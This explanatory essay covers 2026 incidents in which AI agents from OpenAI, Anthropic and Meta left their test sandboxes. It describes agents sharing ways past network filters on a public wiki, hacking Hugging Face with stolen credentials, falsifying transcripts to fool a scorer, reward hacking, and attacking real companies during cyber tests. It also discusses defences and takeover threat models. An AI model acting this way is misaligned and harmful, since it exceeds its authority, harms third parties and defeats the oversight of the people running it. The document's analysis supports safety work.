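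The first signs came on 11 May, when agents made test edits on a wiki's practice page. The technology site tbreak reports that agents also tried to edit a group of German-language wikis that day. On 24 May they managed to edit one of these, DSEWiki, a dormant site for software developers, and began posting lists of links there.

A human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam, but more followed. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and over the next week the agents made about 13,000 edits, an average of more than one a minute. They wrote to one another, pooled their answers, and shared ways to get around their restrictions.

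The moderator was meanwhile deleting pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June the agents worked this out and began making backup copies with names starting "ZZZ", which would be among the last deleted. One agent posted a notice about the deletions, with the name of a page to try if the current one was deleted.

According to Mowshowitz's timeline, visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses appeared on the wiki on 21 and 22 June. The agents' activity fell suddenly to zero on 22 June, and the researchers reasonably inferred that OpenAI had probably intervened. But Willison's timeline also shows a final burst of edits on a different topic on 1 and 2 July, so either the intervention was incomplete or another group of agents had found the wiki.

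Besides sharing answers, the agents tried to predict which questions they would get and posted regular signals to find out when they would be terminated, according to a summary by Larsen that Mowshowitz quotes. They also tried to exploit weaknesses in the wiki's software. Larsen described them as "hyper-focused on succeeding at their tasks". This fits most of what they did, including the signals, since an agent with a few seconds per question would benefit from knowing when its time will run out.

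OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used wikis as impromptu message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). OpenAI's decision not to disclose this earlier became a separate controversy. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that the company presented the episode as misalignment, not a security breach. The company also objected to the word "hacking", according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

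OpenAI has a point about that word. DSEWiki accepted edits from the public, so an agent that posted there did not have to bypass any access controls. It broke OpenAI's rule, which in the terms used earlier is closer to breaking out than to breaking in. The attempts against the wiki's software are harder to excuse, because websites don't invite visitors to attack their software. The posts were also not what the wiki's owners had in mind, since they had offered a place to write about programming, not to store another company's test answers.

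### What the numbers and the posts can tell us

Press reports give different totals, but they can mostly be reconciled. The 18,000 figure covers posts on what noze calls "a handful of public wikis". *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, from ICTbusiness, reports nearly 17,000 edits by agents on DSEWiki alone. Reuters counted more than 15,000, which is consistent with either figure. Some articles attribute all 18,000 posts to DSEWiki, which appears to be a simplification.

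These are counts of edits, not of separate messages or ideas. An agent that corrected a page five times made five edits, and each backup copy counted as another. The number of agents is even less certain. The posts carried about 3,700 different names, but one agent could have used several, and several agents could have shared one.

Accounts also differ on the dates. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that the activity went unnoticed until late August. The moderator noticed it on 2 June but took it for spam and, as far as anyone has reported, did not recognise it as the work of AI agents. The headline gives the duration as two months, but the main activity lasted six weeks, from 11 May to 22 June.

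More importantly, the accounts disagree about what the agents had been asked to do. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the exercise as probably a test of hacking ability. The other accounts describe a look-up task, and the posts support them. For example, the backup page named in the agents' warning referred to construction wages, which would be an odd subject for a hacking test. The difference matters because OpenAI's defenders could say that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had been told to hack something, but they could not say the same of agents that were looking up wages.

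The researchers had to work from the posts alone because only OpenAI had access to the agents' written reasoning, according to Ars Technica. They also had to infer that the agents were OpenAI's. About half of the names referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026), and ICTbusiness reports that 98.5 percent of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service. Anyone can choose a misleading name or rent a cloud server, so this evidence was only suggestive until OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

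Because the agents' reasoning is not public, outsiders cannot tell how the agents understood their restriction. They knew it existed, since they discussed how to get round it, but an agent might have seen it as a rule it ought to obey, a technical fault, or part of the puzzle. Any of these could have led to the same post. The exact wording of their instructions would help to settle how deliberate the violation was, but that is not public either.

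It is also unclear how so many agents ended up on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that they may have been in training. If an early agent used DSEWiki by chance and scored well, training could have strengthened the habit until new agents started out knowing where to look. This would closely match the process that Nakano and colleagues described in 2021, with a German wiki in place of Wikipedia. But this is only a hypothesis, and there are simpler ones. The agents seem to have known which software had the flaw and to have searched for sites that used it. That knowledge was hardly secret, since Kimi K3 could name suitable kinds of software when the researchers asked.

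### The other sites

Days later, on 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had also reached a chemistry class's wiki, text-sharing sites and a university statistics page. Byrd said that the agents "tried a variety of venues" and that the new traces came from both before and after the period in the original report. The researchers believed these agents were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face, because this group had been allowed to use the web from the start. These cases were also separate from the message board that, according to METR (2026), roughly 1,200 agents had used inside OpenAI's own systems.

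Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who joined the search after the first report. They counted at least 14 sites, and the researchers added ten to their report. Most of the sites were small, and nobody had confirmed them or traced them to a particular company. OpenAI has acknowledged only that its agents wrote to "several internet sites". Some of the unconfirmed traces may come from other companies' agents or from ordinary spam programs, which have been filling abandoned wikis with links for years.

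The best-documented later case concerns Wikipedia. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, published an investigation of agents it believed to be OpenAI's. The agents had edited its wikis without the approval Wikipedia requires for automated accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying that almost all the edits were tests and that they did not appear on pages general readers could see. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, but it said heavy traffic from the agents may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May.

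Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that some edits seemed designed to misuse a citation tool to collect other data for the agents. The tool normally fetches details of a source from elsewhere on the web. Agents also tried without success to use a public note-taking tool in the same way. Other agents used the note-taking tool to keep notes on their tasks, though this did not seem to develop into coordination.

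Nakano and colleagues imagined a model that edits Wikipedia to invent a source. Five years later, agents did edit Wikimedia's sites, but the foundation's findings suggest they did so to use its tools rather than to exploit its reputation. No reader is known to have been misled.

### A resource, or only a place to talk?

The agents did gain a modest resource. If an answer takes a minute to find and the deadline is ten seconds, an agent working alone will fail, however capable it is. But once another agent has posted the answer, every later agent with the same question can read it in time. The wiki also gave the agents a memory that lasted beyond any single run, and they made some effort to protect it by creating backup pages.

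One could object that the agents gained little from this. They got no money, and nothing suggests that the wiki gave them computing power. Most of what they stored there was useful only for passing a particular test, and a moderator could delete it at any moment.

*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which AI agents spread a way to cheat by communicating with each other. The researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems, a bulletin board, private messages and a shared library of accepted solutions, and told them not to cheat. After about an hour, when the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. News of the flaw spread through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems, including some that no mathematician has solved.

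About 14 percent of the agents used the trick. Another 24 percent refused and objected, some by filing formal complaints, and the rest never found out about it. The channel made one agent's discovery powerful because a small minority could use it before most of the others knew about it. This was a staged test with channels the agents were allowed to use, but the same thing could happen on a channel that agents made for themselves.

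The tips on evading restrictions were therefore probably the most valuable posts on DSEWiki, more valuable than the answers about wages. One tip described a second gap in OpenAI's controls, which let agents send kinds of request that the filter should have blocked. Following that tip was escalation in the strict sense. Through the wiki, one agent's success could help many others, as in the earlier calculation where shared lessons raised the odds of success.

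The agents were still far from being able to support themselves. They could use the wiki only while OpenAI ran them and the site's owners kept the server on. When OpenAI apparently intervened, their activity stopped almost at once.

### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is for the developer to route the agent's traffic through a filter that blocks every site not on a permitted list. This works well for an agent that needs only a few known databases, and might have been enough for questions about US statistics. It works much less well for open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance which sites will be useful.

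Even a short list of approved sites can leave gaps. Willison infers that OpenAI's filter generally allowed only GET requests but made exceptions for a small set of approved domains. One of these exceptions gave the agents their second gap. A permitted site may also let people write, as Wikipedia does, or fetch material from elsewhere on request, as Wikimedia's citation tool does. If the agents had managed to misuse that tool, permission to visit one site could have let them read many others. A developer therefore has to consider what each site on the list can do, which takes longer than deciding whether it is reputable.

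Inspecting outgoing traffic can catch requests that a list misses. A filter can examine the full address of a GET request, not just its method, and hold back the request if it looks like an instruction to save or delete something. But the format of such instructions varies between programs, and an ordinary search also contains text that the agent chose. A filter that is too strict will block legitimate research, and one that is too lenient will miss instructions to unfamiliar software.

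The pattern of traffic is easier to inspect than the meaning of each request. Agents answering questions about American statistics had little reason to visit a dormant German programming site, let alone make 13,000 edits there in a week. Counting requests by destination might have exposed this. OpenAI seems to have noticed eventually, but its addresses appeared on the wiki four weeks after the first successful post.

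A developer can avoid the problem altogether by giving the agent stored copies of web pages. The agent's requests then never reach a live site, so it doesn't matter how that site would have responded. But the copies go out of date, and Nakano and colleagues gave WebGPT live access partly so that its answers would be current. Outdated copies would have mattered little in a test about published statistics, but an assistant that checks train times needs current information.

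Tripwires, which Nakano and colleagues proposed, are most useful before an agent reaches the open web. A developer could set up a decoy wiki with the old flaw inside a closed test environment and see whether agents with read-only access write to it. Any edit would show that the restriction does not hold. Such a decoy might have recorded behaviour like the test edits of 11 May, which came 13 days before the agents first wrote to DSEWiki. However, a tripwire catches only the behaviour that its designer thought of. An agent might also recognise a decoy and leave it alone, so the absence of edits would not prove that the restriction holds.

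Site owners can fix the problem on their side by making their software refuse to save changes that arrive in a GET request. For noze, the way the agents managed to write was a technical detail that one line of configuration could fix. That is true of any single site, but somebody has to add the line, and the sites most likely to have the flaw are those that people stopped maintaining long ago. Owners can also require visitors to log in before they edit, but this discourages the casual contributors on whom wikis depend. It also seems unfair to leave the job mainly to volunteers when the developers whose agents cause the trouble have far more money and staff.

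Moderators can notice things that no filter was designed to look for. DSEWiki's moderator apparently saw the intrusion before OpenAI did, despite having no access to the agents' instructions or reasoning. But a moderator who sees strange links on an old wiki will naturally assume they are spam and delete them. Deleting pages could not stop the agents, and it gave them a pattern to adapt to. To get the agents stopped, the moderator would have needed to know whose they were and whom to contact.

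Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, takes up another idea from the DeepMind researchers, which is to give agents an official channel and monitor it. If agents will look for ways to communicate anyway, people may learn more by providing a channel they can read. The agents on DSEWiki wrote in ordinary language on a public site, so at least some agents will communicate in the open. But an official channel can spread a bad idea just as fast as an improvised one. In DeepMind's experiment, the objecting agents reported the cheating through the feedback channel, but the cheating continued because nobody was monitoring the channel at the time.

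## A worked case of hacking: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

About two weeks after the main burst of edits to DSEWiki stopped, a different group of OpenAI agents began leaving messages for one another inside the company's systems. Within five days they had broken out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. No person directed the attack. OpenAI had told each agent to hack only the practice program assigned to it, and only in one specified way.

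Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first public account of the attack, written before the company knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), came out the same day and is the fullest account of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts and messages.

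### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Each agent receives a target program and a description of one weakness in it. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", arbitrary data hidden in the target, and submit it as proof. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

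Many of the tasks could not be done this way, which the test's developers had not intended. Wijk and colleagues point out that it is not always easy to tell whether a weakness can be exploited. In one agent's task, the weakness affected only output that the program immediately threw away, so it could never reveal a flag. The developers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the targets were impossible in this sense. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Both figures could be right if models had solved some of the "impossible" tasks by unintended means.

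About 95 percent of the agents ran on an experimental OpenAI model that was trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do. It also let some agents work for far longer than its customers' agents can. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. Of the tasks discussed there, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had solved.

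### The warnings

The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. They often needed to install software, so OpenAI ran a shared internal package store where they could download it. In May, some agents in training discovered that they could also leave files there. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task wrote a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and began adding their own. They did not have to exploit a flaw, since OpenAI had given them credentials for the store.

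By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw in the store that let them reach the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams had noticed some of this activity. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. A security alarm went off the next day. The on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the improvised message board, but advised that the test could continue.

On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. Engineers discovered the intrusion, rebuilt the store and closed the flaws they knew about, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for its response did not yet know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some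 of them could have triggered an earlier response.

The rebuild erased the old messages, but the experimental model kept what it had learned. OpenAI had trained that model while agents could still use the store to communicate and reach the internet. Its training had also rewarded some kinds of cheating. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it exactly and was rewarded. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that cheating and unauthorised probing had both increased as training went on.

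### From a message board to another company's servers

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Late on 8 July, the agent with the discarded output concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help in a part of the rebuilt store that other agents could see. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages there. One agent wrote when it found the messages, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

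The first resource the agents gained was therefore one another's help. The isolation between them failed because nobody had designed the package store to keep its users apart. Any agent with permission to install software could post to it.

Within an hour, one agent suggested how the test generated its flags, and another later confirmed that the method worked. Any agent could now calculate its own flag without attacking anything, which would have been enough for a perfect score. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that an AI scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, but most of what the agents did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, came from their efforts to fool one.

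The second resource was internet access. OpenAI's network controls blocked the agents from connecting to outside sites, but the package store could still connect, and the agents found new flaws that let them send requests through it. On 9 July they also took over a program that had no password protection, which a customer of another company was running on a cloud service. This gave them a computer outside OpenAI with much freer internet access, which they used as a base for the later attack.

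On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset. OpenAI counted 14 of them. The barrier that failed here was the secrecy of the credentials, which were already public before any agent found them. The agent posted them on the message board, so its discovery gave every agent there a way to use other people's accounts.

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. The company automatically processes datasets that users upload, and the agent that had found the credentials built a dataset that made the servers disclose some of their files, which contained more credentials. That afternoon, another agent got a server to run its commands. Both attacks worked because the company's machines failed to keep data from strangers separate from instructions.

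After that, each gain led to others. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands in one place to having administrator control over several groups of servers. They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging service, and downloaded four private collections of its code. About 700 agents took part in all.

The agents found little of use for the test. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test.

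At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but they could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face had noticed the attack with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts. When its staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack records, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. The attackers had operated with the filters off, so the filters hindered only the victim, which is an awkward result for AI safety.

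OpenAI was slower to detect the attack. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It realised that its own agents might be responsible only on 20 July, after investigating an alarm about something else. Agents running on a different experimental model had found key material left in the package store by the earlier agents, many of which were no longer running. They used it to regain administrator control of the store, and that day's agents got deep into OpenAI's own research systems.

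### What the agents wanted

Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* said in July that the AI thought Hugging Face might have the answer key, and Hugging Face's own investigators reached a similar conclusion. The investigators had a record of what the agents did on Hugging Face's systems, but not most of the agents' written reasoning.

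Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts at the test. When the model picked one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. The two motives also overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might show how it was scored.

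More important for the argument about resources, two-thirds of the agents expressed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. Forty-four were partly just exploring. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers admitted that the records it wanted might show only failures, but thought they might still contain something new and that it could "help broader ecosystem". The broader interest in credentials and infrastructure fits instrumental convergence, although the investigators did not report an agent that wanted the credentials for anything beyond the test.

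The agents generally understood that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, they found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task.

The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part. It saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets and decided to stay away from them. They also describe an agent that had a key it could have used to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to on ethical grounds, but went on using stolen credentials.

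In another case, an agent found that it could send email from the computer the group had taken over. It considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this might count as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). It asked for consent on the message board, another agent vetoed it, and the first agent complied. It seems strange that agents would break into a company but not send an email, but the difference may be that this time another agent objected.

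A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none did. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its job, while another noted that there was no user to notify. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead. OpenAI could probably improve this fairly easily by giving every agent an obvious way to report a problem, though agents that had decided to cheat would have little reason to use it.

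### Agents that gave up their own chances

The group was studying the scorer, but an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never finds out how the scorer handled that answer. The group could learn more if one agent ran an experiment and arranged for the others to get the results afterwards. Some experiments were likely to ruin that agent's own attempt at the test, and a few could crash it.

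One coordinating agent, which had taken over the notes of the board's founder, appointed other agents as recruiters. They looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to volunteer. Some recruiters pressed hard. When one agent tried to delay an experiment it had agreed to, a recruiter told it that it had nothing left to lose, that the results would "save hundreds", and that it should "please honor commit". The agent was reluctant, but it seems to have gone ahead. In an earlier case, a volunteer tried to make its own environment reset and was not heard from again. Within ten minutes, the others were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

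Wijk and colleagues describe this as altruism towards peers, and some of the agents used the same word. But many volunteers had already seen their calculated flag and believed that the imaginary scorer would disqualify them for it, so they may have volunteered partly because they had little to lose. One agent with a very large remaining budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

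But self-interest does not explain everything, because a purely selfish agent with no chance of passing would have had no reason to help other agents. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and the habit carried over to an unofficial channel. Not every agent put the group first. The agent that had proposed a major line of these experiments considered running an ambitious version itself, decided the risk to its own task was too high, and removed its preparations minutes before submitting.

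### Falsified records and the limits of the investigation

Because the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, some also tried to falsify them. At least 20 percent of the agents studied showed a clear interest in doing this, and in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, an agent succeeded. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. They found no agent that had managed to remove earlier evidence against itself.

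The agents seem to have been thinking almost entirely about the automated scorer, and very rarely wrote about deceiving people. But a person investigating the incident would have to rely on the same transcripts. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues report false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the company's monitors use a different record, but neither account makes clear whether they do. An agent had to make visible preparations before it could falsify anything, so a careful reader could at least tell where to be suspicious.

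The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and showing bias toward the agents in the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They could not question the other model, which was experimental, at all.

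Their data covered a little over 90 percent of the message board activity from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The broad sequence of events is still fairly certain, because Hugging Face reconstructed much of the attack from its own records. The claims about motives are less certain, particularly the claim that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, since more skilful deception would have been harder to find.

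### Why so many joined

After one agent showed that the first attack on Hugging Face worked, participation rose within hours from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the board. These agents were not typical of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Most of those that reached the board had done so because they were already looking for a way to cheat.

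*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), published in November, helps separate the group's influence from the tendencies the agents brought to it. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code just to satisfy them. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

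Among agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then let agents see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted it, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The agents on OpenAI's message board never learned whether the scorer had accepted anyone's cheating, so Vaid's other conditions are a closer match. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw those cheats (59 of 172) also cheated. In another, Vaid arranged 256 agents in a network where each could see the work of six neighbours, without labels showing what the system had accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

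One possible reason is that agents take a teammate's cheating as permission. Another is that it shows them a working method they might not have found alone. Vaid found evidence for both, and both fit the events of 11 July. Agents began rushing to join when one posted a working copy of the attack, and agents cited their peers' existing involvement.

Warnings greatly reduced cheating if they came early. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When one honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, the number fell to 12, and with two warnings it fell to 2. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents still cheated despite a warning. The veto on OpenAI's message board fits this pattern, since one clear objection stopped the email. An equally clear objection to the attack itself, early on 11 July, might have kept many agents out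 of it, but this is a guess, because breaking into a company is much more serious than passing a faulty test.

The effect also depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Most of Vaid's agents ran on a single OpenAI model from the same GPT-5.6 series as Sol. The results are therefore good evidence that agents like those in the attack are easily influenced by their peers, but weaker evidence that all AI agents are.

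### Half way to a takeover, or cheating in a badly built test?

In a personal assessment a few days after the investigation came out, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases had typically involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. This one involved over a thousand agents that worked together for days, passed projects on when their runs ended, and tried to falsify their records.

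Cotra thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. They might then compromise the systems meant to detect them, recruit newer models, and gradually take control of the company as it handed more of its work to AI. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, or by the end of February 2027. A section of Patel's podcast interview with Cotra is titled "The clearest warning shot we might ever get", on the reasoning that later groups might hide better.

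One reader replied that most ways of taking over the world, such as a sudden robot coup or advanced nanotechnology, would not be available in six months. This partly misses the point, because Cotra's six months referred to the rogue deployment, not the takeover. A better objection is that "half way" has no clear meaning without a scale. The agents had come a long way in numbers and cooperation, but had made hardly any progress towards having an aim that would last beyond the test. If that is the hardest part, they were much less than half way, but Cotra's estimate is more reasonable if training could produce such an aim as easily as it seems to have produced the cooperation.

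OpenAI interprets the attack as "an outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led agents astray. Some critics put more weight on the company's failures. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* urges journalists and researchers to investigate the social and organisational processes behind the attack. One of Cotra's readers asked why OpenAI had not simply used machines with no connection to the internet or to each other.

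If these people are right, similar attacks should become rare once developers repair the tasks, isolate the agents properly and monitor them. OpenAI has some evidence for this. When it gave models the instructions and software that its customers' agents use, they were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. It also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, which it ran when it already knew what to look for.

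If Cotra is right, better environments will help for a while, but more capable agents will find the remaining gaps and start hiding from people as well as from scorers. One sign would be an agent that tried to keep itself running or keep its access after its task had ended. The record so far favours the calmer view on this point. Agents did pass on notes and credentials, but the attack quickly faded when many of them stopped on 12 July.

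The word "outlier" is harder to accept, because the trouble in May began with a spreadsheet exercise and a missing file rather than a hacking test, and the agents on DSEWiki were looking up statistics. OpenAI concedes that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to make sure that every problem can be solved in the intended way. Agents in ordinary use will also be given tasks they cannot complete, and some will share a system with other agents in the same position.

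The attack is the clearest real example so far of how a little access can be turned into more. The agents turned information into internet access, internet access into credentials, and credentials into control of another company's servers, mostly within four days. The attack gives much less support to the claim that they could keep doing this long enough to survive being shut down. The damage was modest, although 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that a target with weaker security might have fared worse.

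## Hacking: other break-ins, measured ability and defences

Within about two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents under test had also attacked real targets that year. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) adds Google to the list and reports that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, so an agent can evidently gain a good deal without sophisticated methods.

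### Where hacking begins

Hacking means gaining access to all or part of a computer system without permission from whoever is entitled to give it. It doesn't have to take skill, so guessing a weak password counts. Even a sophisticated attack on a practice machine doesn't count, because the owner set the machine aside for that purpose.

Using a password found in public is fairly easy to classify. OpenAI's agents were free to read the dataset where they found the Hugging Face credentials, but using the credentials was hacking because the account holders had not agreed to let the dataset's readers into their accounts.

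It is harder to judge an agent that uses a genuine permission for the wrong purpose, as the gym-booking assistant did. The assistant used a function the gym offered, but the gym meant to give customers control only over their own bookings. Axios calls the episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. That seems fair, though Axios reports no harm beyond the stranger's lost place and does not report who noticed.

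The agent began hacking when it used the flaw against someone else's booking, not when it found the flaw on an ordinary errand. It could have helped the gym by reporting the flaw.

In a test, the tester tells the agent to hack something. The tester can authorise an attack on a practice target, but not on a company that never agreed to take part. The break-ins at Anthropic and Meta were therefore unauthorised, whatever the agents thought they were doing.

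### The break-ins that Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents the company found in its review of past test runs. In each, Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a flag, much as in ExploitGym. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the exercises, which Anthropic ran with the security company Irregular, had a live connection that neither company knew about.

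In the most harmful case, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target through a malicious package that it uploaded to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for money to pay for a phone number but failed to get any, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. This is close to the chain of exchanges that Karnofsky imagined, except that the AI failed to get the money it looked for.

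PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package collected that company's credentials, and Claude, which had not known the company existed, used them to get into one of the company's databases.

In the third case, an internal research model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application using well-known methods. It stopped after working out that the company was real.

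By its July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic looked only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to. The chance of defenders catching the agent on any one attempt, d in the earlier calculation, must have been very small. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. In that case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

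### Whether Claude thought it was a simulation

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation in a longer assessment, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Early in its run, it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of the worry, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

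Anthropic also restarted the run from various points and changed what the model could see. Clearer signs of a real network made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when shown unambiguous proof. In the original run, it had several times responded to signs of a real network by noting that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real.

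Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In July, Anthropic had presented the research model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign, but the model carried on attacking in most of the reruns, which suggests that the decision was partly luck.

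Anthropic now blames "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and "recklessness", in which it keeps working at a task even if this could cause harm. This explanation is more convincing than the old one and reflects worse on the company. It still describes a narrow kind of misalignment. Each agent worked alone on its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no sign that any pursued a goal beyond it or tried to hide what it had done.

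The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem with outside testing companies rather than four separate model failures. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment. But such an environment contains reckless and careful agents equally well, so the model's own conduct matters most when isolation fails, as it did here.

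### Meta and the AI Security Institute

Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breached another company and changed some of its internal systems. The model got in by exploiting a security flaw, according to Fortune (2026). Irregular, which had also worked on this test, told Reuters that it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*). Faulty environments from one supplier therefore contributed to five known incidents at two developers.

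Meta disclosed the break-in on 5 August without naming the victim. Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, questioning how the company isolates its models and how quickly it can detect unusual behaviour.

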